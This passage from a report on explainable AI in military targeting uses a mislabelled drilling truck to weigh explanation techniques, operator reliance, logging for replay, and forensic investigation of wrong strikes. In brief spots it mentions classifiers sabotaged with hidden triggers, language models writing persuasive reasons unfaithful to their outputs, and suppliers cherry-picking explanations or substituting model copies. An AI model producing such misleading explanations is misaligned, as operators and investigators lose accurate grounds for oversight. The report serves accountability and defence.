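The last column shows accuracy, which many experiments report but which would be a misleading guide here. The persuasive explanation has the highest accuracy, even though it leads to attacks on ten more wrong vehicles than no explanation does. An operator who approves everything has the second-highest. Launchers are so common in this set that any pressure to approve raises accuracy.

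Compared with checking unaided, the informative and alarming explanations each prevent 20 more wrong attacks. The informative one also leads the operator to reject 18 more real launchers, while the alarming one leads to 180 more, or nine for each wrong attack prevented. A commander might accept even that ratio if every rejected vehicle gets a second look, but not if the launchers are about to fire on a town.

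The number of real launchers rejected for each wrong attack prevented also depends on how accurate the system already is. Suppose a better system is wrong about only 10 vehicles in 1,000, and the informative explanation changes the operator's behaviour at the same rates as before. The operator would catch five errors with the explanation, compared with three without it, but would also reject about 20 more real launchers. That is about ten launchers for each additional wrong attack prevented. Evidence that an explanation helped people use a poor model therefore doesn't show that they should have it with a good one.

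### Simpler aids

Even informative explanations take time to read. At 9 seconds each, an operator needs two and a half hours to read 1,000 of them. In the same time, the operator could spend an extra minute on each of 150 doubtful recommendations, if there were a way to identify them.

A calibrated score can do some of this, and an operator can read it in under a second. Suppose half of the 1,000 recommendations have calibrated scores of 0.94 and the other half 0.86. The first half then contains 30 errors and the second half 70, so the operator knows to check the second half more carefully. *Engaging with AI* found that displayed confidence improved people's reliance while detailed explanations changed it little, which is some reason to prefer the number. But a score cannot identify the wrong vehicle within a group, and the drilling truck's 0.91 would not have stood out. A score is also trustworthy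 only where someone has checked its calibration under similar conditions.

A warning that an input is unfamiliar could focus the operator's attention further. If the warning appeared on 150 of the recommendations and those contained 50 of the 100 errors, the operator could use the two and a half hours to spend an extra minute on each flagged recommendation. But a drilling truck may look too much like a launcher for a detector to flag it, which is the same problem Li and colleagues found with cats and dogs.

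The largest gain is likely to come from a second source that does not share the first one's mistakes. The ground team in the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles caught 90 of the 100 errors and rejected 45 launchers, a better result than any row of the table. DAIS makes a related argument for using several kinds of sensor, since an attacker would have to fool all of them in ways that produced a plausible explanation. Using several sensors protects less against accidental errors. A drilling truck has a mast and a warm engine, so it might look like a launcher to both a camera and a heat sensor.

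Ground teams are slow, but an operator can sometimes get a new observation quickly. The hearing in Congress opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, who in 2004 came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. According to Military Times, he made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A faithful explanation of why the car looked hostile would have cited the machine gun, which Ellison could already see.

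War on the Rocks proposes that another AI system challenge each recommendation before a person sees it. This would take little of the operator's time, and the challenger could check the recommendation against maps or recent reports more thoroughly than a person could in 20 seconds. Like a second sensor, it can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same error itself. A challenger trained on the same pictures, none of which showed drilling rigs, would probably also mistake a rig for a launcher.

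Sometimes the operator needs only one fact about the evidence. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, which checking for a male voice would not have revealed. As with the old data blamed for the Minab strike, the date when someone last confirmed who was carrying the phone could help more than the reason for the match. If that was months ago, the officer would know what to check before approving the strike.

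## Which audience current explanation techniques serve

An operator with 20 seconds can read a line or two of text, but most explanation techniques produce outputs such as coloured images, lists of weights or sets of old photographs. Someone then has to work out what the output means for the vehicle on the screen. Whom a technique helps depends largely on how much knowledge and time this takes.

### How seven techniques would treat the drilling truck

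Saliency maps are a form of feature importance, a type of explanation that gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed organisations about their use of explanations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* and found that feature importance was by far the most popular type. Its most common version uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it.

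Suppose an engineer divides the image of the drilling truck into two regions, the mast and the ground. The score for "launcher" is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.70 with only the mast visible, 0.20 with only the ground visible and 0.91 with both visible. Revealing the mast adds 0.60 if the ground is still hidden and 0.71 if it is already visible, so the mast's Shapley value is the average, 0.655. The ground's value, calculated the same way, is 0.155. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.91. With 20 regions there are more than a million combinations. Scoring them all would take almost nine hours at 30 milliseconds each, so practical tools estimate the values from a sample.

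The engineer learns that the mast matters most and can test whether that holds for other trucks. The map helps an operator less, as the husky example showed. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, warn that a map that highlights plausible features can confirm what a reader already believes unless it comes with counterexamples. A map that highlights meaningless patches may make users distrust the system.

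Another approach is to show training images. The simpler form retrieves those that resemble the new image, and Preece and colleagues consider it especially suitable for users because experts in many fields already reason from examples. In their illustration, a traffic camera's picture appears between two training pictures, one with slightly less congestion and one with slightly more. An operator could compare the truck with three launchers in a few seconds and might notice that the launchers all have launch tubes. But three launchers with long masts might make the wrong label more convincing.

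The more ambitious form looks for the training images that most affected the output. The influence of a training image *z* on a new image *x* is −∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*), where *L* is the model's error on an image, ∇*L* is the slope of that error with respect to the model's internal settings, and the matrix *H* describes how the slope of the total training error changes with those settings. A large negative result means that giving *z* more weight in training would have made the model more confident in its label for *x*. If someone had labelled 40 images of drilling rigs as launchers, this method might rank those images highest, and anyone who knows what a rig looks like could then spot the mistake.

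It often works less well in practice. An insurance organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study found the calculation too slow for showing results to customers. Many of the "influential" drivers it returned were also outliers that influenced every prediction, so they did not help explain any particular one.

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's output. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a rejected borrower who would have received the loan with $5,000 more income. For an image, the smallest change may be noise too faint for a person to notice. Attackers can use the same calculation to fool a model, so engineers can use the result to assess how fragile the model is, but it gives an operator nothing to check.

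The method is more useful if it considers only changes that could really happen. An operator who learns that the label would change if the mast were folded down knows what to wait for. An investigator would want to know which changes would have brought the score below the 0.85 threshold, even if "launcher" had remained the most likely label.

Concept-based explanations use properties that people already have words for. To test whether a network relies on masts, engineers collect images with and without them and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two sets. They then calculate how the launcher score changes along that direction. The result usually describes the network's behaviour over many images.

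Developers can also build concepts into the system. One organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study detects drowsy drivers by training separate networks to recognise closed eyes, yawns and other signs, then combining their outputs in a simple model. A similar model for identifying launchers might detect a mast and stabilising legs but no launch tubes. An operator could check all three against the video, and the missing tubes would be a good reason to refuse. But each detector can be wrong, and developers have to think of the right concepts beforehand.

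A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. Suppose a short set of rules agrees with the recognition model on 950 of 1,000 vehicles. If the drilling truck is among the other 50, the rules cannot explain its score. Even where the rules and the model agree, they may do so for different reasons. LIME, a popular tool, builds a surrogate for one output by making many altered copies of the input and fitting a simple formula to the scores the model gives them. It chooses the copies at random, so two runs can give different reasons for the same label. An investigator should therefore ask for several runs, but an operator would see only one.

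Engineers can also study the network's internal parts. For example, they might find units that respond to long diagonal shapes and switch them off to see whether the 0.91 falls. Preece and colleagues noted in 2018 that some people called such work "artificial neuroscience", and saw no prospect of a readable chain of reasoning at the level of individual artificial neurons. Researchers have since looked for combinations of neurons that match recognisable features. These combinations give engineers something better to test, but an investigator would need a specialist to run and interpret the tests.

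Finally, a language model can write the reasons. It may receive the label and some information about the image, or one model may produce both the label and the text. Readers need no technical knowledge to understand "long mast on a heavy chassis, consistent with a launcher." But a model can learn to write convincing reasons without learning to report what produced the score. The experiments on persuasive explanations show that readers easily accept such text when the answer is wrong.

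| Technique | Knowledge it demands | Operator, within seconds | Investigator | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | How the method works and what the highlighted parts are | Rarely | As a lead to test | Yes, especially over many images |
| Training examples | Knowledge of vehicles to read them, machine learning to find them | Possibly, if the system retrieves them in advance | Yes, above all to find wrong labels | Yes, to correct the data |
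| Counterfactual | Which changes are physically possible | Yes, if it suggests something to look for | Yes, to test what would have stopped the recommendation | Yes, to measure fragility |
| Concepts | Knowledge of vehicles | Yes, if the video shows them | Yes, if the developers built them in | Yes |
| Surrogate model | How closely it imitates the original | Only as a short rule | With expert help | Yes, as an approximation |
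| Internal parts | Advanced machine learning | No | Only through a specialist | Yes, given enough time |
| Written reasons | Little to read them, much to verify them | Easy to read but unsafe to rely on | As evidence of what the operator read | As a hypothesis |

The last three columns are inferences from how the techniques work, not results of trials with soldiers. Built-in concepts and realistic counterfactuals look most promising for operators because both point to something visible in the scene.

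### What DARPA's programme built and found

DARPA's programme aimed to serve end users, and its slides from November 2017 list questions a user should be able to ask, including why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, and how to correct an error. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists, the programme supported analysts and also worked on recording the actions of unmanned systems. Such a record would also help someone reviewing a mission afterward.

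The programme's teams took three approaches, according to a 2021 DARPA presentation by Matt Turek, who led the project. They modified deep networks to learn more explainable features, developed alternatives that were easier to interpret, and fitted surrogates to existing models.

Guided Zoom can use explanations to correct a classifier's labels, so an operator would benefit without seeing an explanation. It compares the evidence behind a decision with the evidence the classifier learned to use in training. On a set of aircraft images, it raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9%, or 14 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 images.

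In a medical project, radiologists saw training examples chosen to explain why an algorithm had diagnosed a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than the condition itself. Wood's handlers would value that ability, but an operator who correctly predicts that the model will label a truck "launcher" still doesn't know whether the truck is one.

Another tool helped people find classifiers that someone had sabotaged during training so that a hidden trigger would make them fail. As of September 2020, people using it did better than automated systems alone. Its obvious users are security engineers, and an investigator who suspected sabotage could ask them to run it.

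The programme's user studies had 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom took part without supervision, some through online services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. People preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong. However, the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

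The finding about wrong answers is encouraging for targeting, but it seems to conflict with the later experiment in which explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions. Both results can be true if the effect depends on the kind of explanation. Turek's slides give no effect sizes, so they cannot show which kind would help an operator or by how much.

For decisions that have no right answer, the presentation proposed comparing a machine's responses with those of chosen human decision-makers to see how closely they align. The comparison could help a commander decide whether to trust a system, and it requires no explanation of any single output.

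### Reviewing an agent with After-Action Review for AI

The programme's notional timeline for developing and using a system also included after-action reviews. In the DARPA-funded paper *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted the US Army's method so that one person could assess an AI agent. The assessor first learns the rules and the agent's objectives, then repeatedly predicts what should happen, watches what does happen and explains why. After seeing the agent's explanation, the assessor suggests improvements.

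Dodge and colleagues tried the method in two qualitative studies at Oregon State University. Participants assessed an agent playing a custom StarCraft II game in which each side buys units that then fight along two lanes without further control. The first study had 11 students who knew strategy games but had taken no AI classes. Each worked alone with a researcher, thinking aloud and using paper explanations. They stopped at every third decision, and in the first study the researcher also asked whether they would let the AI make such decisions for them. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, though some found them repetitive.

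The second study gave each of 22 students one of two kinds of explanation in interactive software. The model-free version showed only the agent's estimate of how good each possible action was. The model-based version also showed what the agent expected the enemy to do and how the game would look afterward. The researchers created the model-free version by hiding these predictions, so both groups watched the same agent make the same choices. Students stopped at seven important decisions and had two minutes to study each explanation.

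Students could show when the agent's predictions were wrong. One pointed out that the agent had expected marines but that only two immortals, a different kind of unit, had appeared. The model-free group made four criticisms based on the explanations, all disagreeing with the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend its money. The model-based group made nine, several about specific failed predictions. Across all categories, the researchers recorded 48 uses of the explanations in the model-based group's answers and 20 in the model-free group's.

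Dodge and colleagues say the study was too small for a meaningful statistical comparison, and that it measured the richness of people's understanding, not its accuracy. Some students in the first study also read too much into the explanations. They felt certain of the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two rounds ahead.

The finding is hard to apply directly to a recognition model, because a label such as "launcher" doesn't predict what happens next. A system could add a prediction, for example that a launcher in this area usually moves within an hour of stopping. If the vehicle stayed there all day while its crew fed pipes into the ground, the operator would have a reason to reject the label. An operator would have time for this check before a planned strike, but not during a 20-second approval.

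After-Action Review for AI helps people judge whether and when to rely on an agent. It is not a method for investigating accidents, and it has no steps for securing evidence, interviewing the people involved or establishing who changed a setting. Dodge and colleagues leave open whether it is rigorous enough for catastrophic failures and fast enough for real-time analysis. It would fit best before deployment, or in a unit's regular reviews of a system already in use.

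### Who uses explanations in practice

Bhatt and colleagues found through interviews that engineers are the main users of explanations. They spoke to about 20 data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and to about 30 people at roughly 20 organisations about how they used such tools.

Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues summarise, five served engineers and three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. Like targeting operators, these three groups act on a model's output. A content moderator can see which word contributed most to a review being flagged as malicious and judge it at a glance, but an operator would find it much harder to judge a patch of colour on a distant truck.

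An organisation that watches drivers' faces provides the closest parallel to image recognition in targeting. Its engineers used heatmaps to find out why the model detected smiles where there were none, and found that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. But they could not usefully combine heatmaps from 100 million video frames. An investigator could study the heatmap from one attack by hand, but would need a different method to find out whether the same fault affected thousands of other identifications.

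Organisations said they did not show explanations to end users because some took too long to compute, some could reveal private training data, and many conflicted with what experts in the field believed. Many organisations defined success as bringing the explanation closer to the expert's intuition. That goal is dangerous for targeting because an expert who also mistakes the drilling truck for a launcher would approve of an explanation that cites the mast.

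Later papers repeat the conclusion without adding much evidence. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) says that developers use current techniques to debug models while regulators and end users rarely receive explanations, and cites the interviews. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) makes the same claim and cites the same interviews. The agreement between the three papers rests largely on that one set of interviews. They are now about seven years old and cover uses in finance, insurance, healthcare, facial recognition and content moderation, not in armed forces.

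Suresh and colleagues suggest that the pattern might arise because researchers often don't say whom a method is for, so it ends up clearest to the people who build models. They also separate what someone needs from what that person knows. An auditor may want the same detail as an engineer without having the same training, and an investigator of the drilling-truck attack would probably be in this position. Expertise can also come from experience. An operator who grew up near wells might recognise the truck at once, while the engineer who trained the model might never have seen one.

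In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned human or user testing and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their explanations on people.

The true share is probably higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had tested explanations with users. On either figure, most researchers who propose an explanation method do not test whether people understand its explanations.

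Existing tests often have the wrong participants. Many of the 128 papers relied on college students, even for tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts, and some had only two or three experts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) cites a review of research on explaining agents that learn by trial and error, in which 16 papers were about games and one was about defence.

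Haque and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of end users and found that users need an explanation to come in a suitable format, contain all the necessary information, be accurate and be up to date. Twenty seconds is too short for a complete explanation. Old data reportedly led to the Minab strike, but a saliency map does not show an image's date.

### One stored explanation with three layers

Preece and colleagues propose a way to serve several audiences without producing a separate explanation for each. The system would create one object containing everything, and each person would open the parts they need. It has three layers:

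- Traceability connects the explanation to the model's internal state, to show how the model reached its output. Preece and colleagues intend it mainly for developers and for theorists, who study how networks work.
- Justification links features of the input to the output in terms people understand, to show that the output was right for the right reasons. Its main audiences are developers and users.
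- Assurance refers to policies or wider knowledge to give people confidence that the system does the right thing in general. It is mainly for users and for ethicists, a group that includes people concerned with accountability and auditing.

One example is a wildlife monitor that labels an animal as a gorilla. Traceability provides a saliency map, justification names the gorilla features it highlights, and assurance includes examples showing that the model does not label people as gorillas.

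*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) applies the layers to a hypothetical military surveillance scenario. A system watching a public market detects what looks like violence. It then obtains a sound recording with rhythmic chanting, and a person with local knowledge recognises a harmless dance. The traceability layer would mark the movements that looked violent, the justification layer would give the meaning inferred from them, and the assurance layer would show that the system had considered both a harmless and an aggressive interpretation. The recording and the person's knowledge correct the error, while the explanation mainly helps people see why they should look further.

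For the drilling truck, the traceability layer might contain a map highlighting the mast, and the justification layer might contain a note that launchers have long masts. Neither would help the operator much. The assurance layer could be decisive if it showed how often the model had mistaken drilling rigs for launchers. If the testers had no pictures of rigs, that entry would be missing, and the operator would need to see the gap. The wildlife monitor's developers could include pictures of people because they knew which confusion to test for.

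The operator also has to open the right layer. In Dodge and colleagues' second study, students had two minutes for each explanation, and 10 of the 21 whose screen recordings survived moved around the diagram or zoomed in but never expanded it. An operator with 20 seconds is even less likely to open a second layer, so the most important warning has to be on the first screen. Choosing what that screen shows is therefore the main design decision, and storing more layers does not make it easier.

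An investigator could benefit more from the shared object. If the operator read that the model had recognised launch tubes, but the traceability layer shows that only the mast affected the score, the investigator could show that the explanation was false. Two unconnected explanations would make this harder, because nobody could be sure that both described the same run of the model.

But the three layers describe the model, and many of the investigator's questions are about people. As Preece and colleagues define them, the layers need not record who set the threshold at 0.85, what the screen displayed, which layers the operator opened or whether the unit allowed more time. The system would have to store that information as well. It should also keep the original image and the model, because investigators would need them to recalculate a traceability layer that turns out to be unreliable.

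One object could therefore serve both people if it gave the operator a short view prepared in advance, and gave the investigator the full contents and a record of how the operator used them. This would work less well if an ally or contractor supplied the model and refused to release the traceability layer. The operator might never notice, but the investigator would be unable to check the rest of the contents.

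### What British guidance says each role needs

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has helped to produce short guidance pages for defence teams working on AI. Dstl's *How much understanding is sufficient?* says that each group needs enough understanding to fulfil its responsibilities:

| Role | What the guidance says the role needs | What could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Simple, actionable information in real time, and practical knowledge of the system's behaviour, failures and limits | Training, clear warnings, and perhaps concepts or realistic counterfactuals |
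| Decision-makers above the operators | A broader understanding of capabilities, risks, ethics and governance | Test results and risk assessments |
| Supervisors | A broader view of performance and risk | Error rates and monitoring over many cases |
| Developers | Detailed knowledge of the design, the origin of the data, failures and vulnerabilities | Full documentation and most of the explanation techniques |

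The third column is an inference, and it shows that an explanation of one output can provide little of this information. To know the system's limits, an operator needs facts about many cases, such as that the model was never tested in mountains. A saliency map of one truck won't reveal this. Supervisors and decision-makers also need information about the whole system, but none of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees reported deploying a global explanation. Developers are the best served, though even they need records to establish where the data came from.

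The page on understanding covers four roles but lists no needs for investigators. Dstl's *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?* includes them as examiners, one of the six roles from Tomsett and colleagues, and gives data scientists, lawyers and policy advisers as examples. A project team that read only the page on understanding could design for all four roles and store nothing for an investigator.

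Both pages carry a disclaimer that they are meant to encourage discussion and do not replace the formal rules in JSP 936, so the omission does not mean that British policy ignores investigators. According to the page on stakeholders, creators often test their own systems or support the testing. That makes sense before deployment, because they understand the model best. But after an attack on a drilling crew, the same engineers might be the only people able to interpret the traceability layer, and they might also have labelled the drilling rigs as launchers.

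## Whether the cause of a wrong identification can be reconstructed afterward

The score of 0.91 in the attack on the drilling crew came from a specific image, processing settings, and model version. If all three were saved, investigators can attempt a replay, which means running the same image through the same model version and settings to reproduce the original output. They can then change one thing at a time and see how the score changes. Otherwise, they can only show how a similar system treats a similar image, which is weaker evidence about this attack.

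### What the system has to record

Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the data, model version, settings and human decisions that produced it. For a recognition model whose output goes to an operator, traceability depends on eight kinds of record.

| Record | What it lets an investigator establish | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | What the camera captured before any processing | Nobody can tell whether the drill was visible at first and lost later |
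| Preprocessing, such as cropping and resizing | Which image the model received | A replay may give a different score for no apparent reason |
| Model version | Which model produced the label | Tests may describe a newer model that behaves differently |
| Thresholds and other settings, with the history of changes | Why a score of 0.91 led to a recommendation | Nobody can tell whether an earlier setting would have prevented it |
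| Output, including the scores for other labels | How close the next label came | Nobody can check whether a replay has succeeded |
| The exact screen | What the operator could see, including warnings | The model's output may pass for what the operator saw |
| Operator actions | Whether the operator zoomed in, opened another source or asked for more time | Investigators depend on memory |
| Synchronised times | The order of events, and which frame was on the screen at the approval | Investigators may match the approval to the wrong picture |

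A version name doesn't reliably identify a model, because a supplier might correct the file and keep the name. A cryptographic hash is safer. It is a short number computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the system logs the hash with every output, investigators can check that they have the model that produced it.

Clocks need the same care. If the camera's clock is two seconds ahead of the one at the operator's desk, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour will appear 22 metres from where it was.

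The record of the screen should include any explanation it displayed, because a false explanation may have contributed to the mistake. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) had people review videos using an activity-recognition system. People who saw inaccurate explanations of the model performed significantly worse than people who saw accurate explanations or none.

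An operator approved the attack on the drilling truck, so at least some of the data reached a ground station that could save them. A weapon that picks its own target and explodes destroys its memory, and the radio link may be too slow to send everything beforehand. High-definition colour video at 25 frames a second comes to about 156 megabytes a second before compression. A link of 5 megabits a second can carry about one 250th of that, so the ground station gets a heavily compressed copy. The model on board may have used the original video, and rerunning it on the copy may not produce the same score.

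The weapon could instead send only the picture that led to the attack. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 640 pixels takes about two seconds to send over the same link, and the label, score and hash add almost no time. But if jamming cuts the link 30 seconds before impact, the decisive picture is lost. Investigators could film a similar truck from a similar angle, but this would show only that the model can make this mistake, not that it did so in this attack.

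### Replaying the attack on the drilling truck

If the ground station saved everything in the table, the investigators can begin by running the image through the saved preprocessing, model and settings. If the score is 0.91 again, they have the right image, preprocessing, model and settings, and a passing fault such as a memory error becomes an unlikely cause. They still do not know why the score was high. If the replay gives 0.62, something in the record is wrong or incomplete, or a fault occurred that did not repeat.

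Investigators should take the model from the equipment the unit used rather than accept a new copy from the supplier. Volkswagen installed software in its cars that reduced their emissions only during tests, and a supplier with something to hide could similarly provide a copy that performs better than the one the unit used.

Investigators can look for the cause by altering the image. When a grey patch covers the mast, the score falls from 0.91 to 0.20, so for this model and this picture, the recommendation depended on something in the covered area. But the patch itself may have caused part of the drop, because the training images contained no trucks with grey rectangles on them. The investigators can check this by covering an equal area elsewhere, replacing the mast with sky, and filming a real rig of the same type with its mast up and then down. If the score drops only when the mast is gone,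 the mast is a cause of the high score in the ordinary sense that the score would have been lower without it.

Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it fails when either of two causes is enough to produce the error. Suppose the truck had also been under a camouflage net. The model might give 0.88 without the mast, 0.87 without the net and 0.30 without either. Someone who removed one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered, since the score stayed above the threshold of 0.85. Investigators therefore need to remove features in combination, and they can miss a cause if they never think of the right combination.

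One picture cannot show whether the model has a general weakness, so the investigators test it on similar images. They collect 200 pictures of drilling rigs, 200 of mobile cranes and 200 of heavy trucks with nothing raised. If 60 rigs, 50 cranes and 4 trucks score above 0.85 for the same wrong label, the model probably has trouble with raised masts in general. The pictures have to vary in background and angle, or the investigators may blame the mast for errors caused by bare ground. The sample also has to be large enough, because a model that makes no mistakes on 20 rigs could still mislabel almost 14% of all rigs, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

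**Searching the training data.** A search of the training data might turn up no rigs at all, or the 40 rigs that someone had labelled as launchers. Retraining on corrected labels can show whether the wrong labels mattered, but one new model is not enough. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the images in random order, so the score can change even if the data stays the same. Suppose five models trained on the original labels give the truck scores between 0.86 and 0.93, and five trained on corrected labels give it scores between 0.71 and 0.84. Because the ranges don't overlap, the investigators could conclude that the labels made a difference. They could not conclude this if the ranges overlapped heavily. For a large model, ten rounds of training may be too expensive.

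To check whether the error had happened before, the investigators search the unit's logs for other recommendations of vehicles with masts. Suppose they find 14 rigs, and that operators rejected 13 of them. The fault then existed long before the attack, and whether anyone should have acted on it is a question of responsibility. The logs may understate the problem, because they may omit vehicles that scored just below the threshold, and some attacked vehicles may never have been correctly identified. Once the engineers have a correction, they should test it on rigs that were not used to find the fault. If the errors disappear there too, and the model still recognises launchers, the investigators have much better evidence that they found the cause.

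All of this concerns the label, not the operator's reasons for approving it.

### When a replay is not enough

Replay works best with a model that stays fixed. A supplier may overwrite the old version with each update, and a system that keeps learning in the field may have no version that lasts more than a day. The remedy is to save a copy of the model at every change. This is a small burden compared with the harm of a wrong strike, but it has to be done before anyone knows that an attack will go wrong.

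Some models give slightly different results on identical inputs. Graphics processors can add long lists of numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding error. A change from 0.9100 to 0.9101 doesn't affect the recommendation, but a vehicle that scored 0.8501, just above the threshold, might fall below it on the next run. Investigators can rerun the system on the same input 1,000 times and report how often it recommends the target.

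The cause of a wrong identification is harder to reconstruct when several models are linked. Suppose the recognition model passes the label "launcher" to a second model that ranks targets, and the second model also uses an old intelligence report of a launcher at the same spot. Investigators can replace the label with the correct one, "drilling rig", and run the second model again. If it still recommends the vehicle as a target because of the old report, a correct label would not have prevented the recommendation. This test is possible only if the system saved what each part passed to the next. Different companies may also own the parts, and each can claim that its part worked as designed.

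### When explanation methods disagree

Besides running their own tests, investigators may use post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate method applied after the model has given its output, such as a saliency map or a LIME surrogate. Two methods can explain the same label differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreements.

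Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' idea of disagreement into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the most important features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

If one method's top five regions are the mast, cab, wheels, shadow and ground, and another's are the mast, cab, wheels, sky and road, they share three of five, so the agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared regions to have the same rank, or to change the score in the same direction.

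On a standard image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had an average feature agreement of 0.95. Gradient methods agreed far less. The pixel importance rankings from two of them had a correlation of 0.001, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On news texts, two explanations usually gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words.

In the image results, LIME and KernelSHAP could agree and still share the same error, because both hide patches of the picture and measure how the score changes. Ranking single pixels is also a much stricter test than ranking patches, because two maps could both highlight the mast and still put its pixels in unrelated orders. An investigator who wants to know whether the mast mattered should compare the methods on whole parts of the vehicle.

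Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of such explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the answers either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that the respondent didn't know.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) offers a partial remedy by letting developers control how much explanations disagree while they train a model. This could make future systems easier to examine, but if investigators retrained the model that mislabelled the truck, they would be examining a different model. Agreement between explanations also doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model, especially if training rewarded agreement. Testing the model directly is more useful here. If one map highlights the mast and another the ground, investigators can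 change each in turn and compare the model's scores.

### When the explanation comes from an interested party

The freedom to choose a method matters more when the person choosing has something to lose. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) defines a context as adversarial if the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Its standard example is a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan. A contractor that has to explain a mistaken strike to a court would be in much the same position. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative context, where Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations help.

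A provider can influence an explanation through the choice of method, its settings, the exact model, and the reference data (the examples with which some methods compare the case). Bordt and colleagues found that, in a set of German credit records, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. All of them were valid, so a bank could pick the least embarrassing one. They also found that two models trained on diabetes records agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. In breast-cancer records, the explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for a model that had learned from random labels.

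The contractor in the drilling-truck case could mislead the investigators without stating anything false. Replacing the mast with a grey patch lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.20, which makes the mast look decisive. Suppose replacing it with a crane's boom lowers the score only to 0.86. A contractor who wanted to deny that the model relied on masts could submit the second result alone. Together, the two results suggest that the model responds to almost any long raised object.

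If an examiner can query the model, Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the provider's explanations and testing the model directly. These tests may resemble an explanation method, but the examiner, rather than the provider, designs and runs them.

They also argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. This is convincing when the question is how to divide credit for a score among parts of the picture. The mast added 0.60 to the truck's score with the ground hidden and 0.71 with the ground visible, and no further fact could settle which is its real share. But for a fixed model and a specified picture, there is a definite answer to whether the score would have stayed above 0.85 if a crane's boom had replaced the mast. A forensic explanation based on such questions avoids most of the objection, though investigators still have to justify their choice of questions.

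These demonstrations used only tables of facts about people, such as income or blood pressure. Extending the results to images is an inference, but the disagreement between gradient methods suggests that a provider would have plenty of choice there too.

#### Checking from outside

Survivors' groups and monitoring organisations usually cannot query a military model, so they might instead collect many official explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024), a follow-up to work by Bordt, von Luxburg and others, proves that this can take an enormous number of cases.

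One approach treats an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to match the model in a small region around the case. The rule's error is how often the two disagree in that region, and an auditor needs several cases from the region to estimate it. With many features, the region can be tiny. If it covers half the range of each of 20 independent features, only about one case in a million falls inside it, and an image has thousands of features. An auditor with the explanations of 100 strikes would probably not have two cases close enough to compare.

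Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking an explanation requires a third party with more access to the model. Their proof does not cover Shapley values, and they say an explanation could pass their check and still mislead in other ways.

*ExpProof* (2025) describes a way to limit cheating while keeping the model secret. The provider first makes a cryptographic commitment to a model, which fixes the model without revealing it. Later, the provider can prove mathematically that the same model produced the output and that a prescribed method, here LIME, produced the explanation. The proof reveals nothing else about the model. This would stop a contractor from switching models or choosing a more favorable explanation method after the attack. Somebody still has to prescribe a good method beforehand, and the proof cannot show that the picture is the one the drone took.

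Courts have dealt with technical evidence that judges could not inspect themselves. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was the first international criminal tribunal to admit forensic DNA and digital satellite images. Its judges considered whether this evidence was authentic, whether other evidence supported it and whether the opposing side could challenge it. A court could judge an explanation of the 0.91 in the same way. The hash would help to authenticate the model, tests on other rigs could support the finding, and an expert for the other side could rerun everything. If the state kept the model secret, the expert could not do so, and the court would have good reason to give the explanation little weight.

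### Reasons that a language model writes

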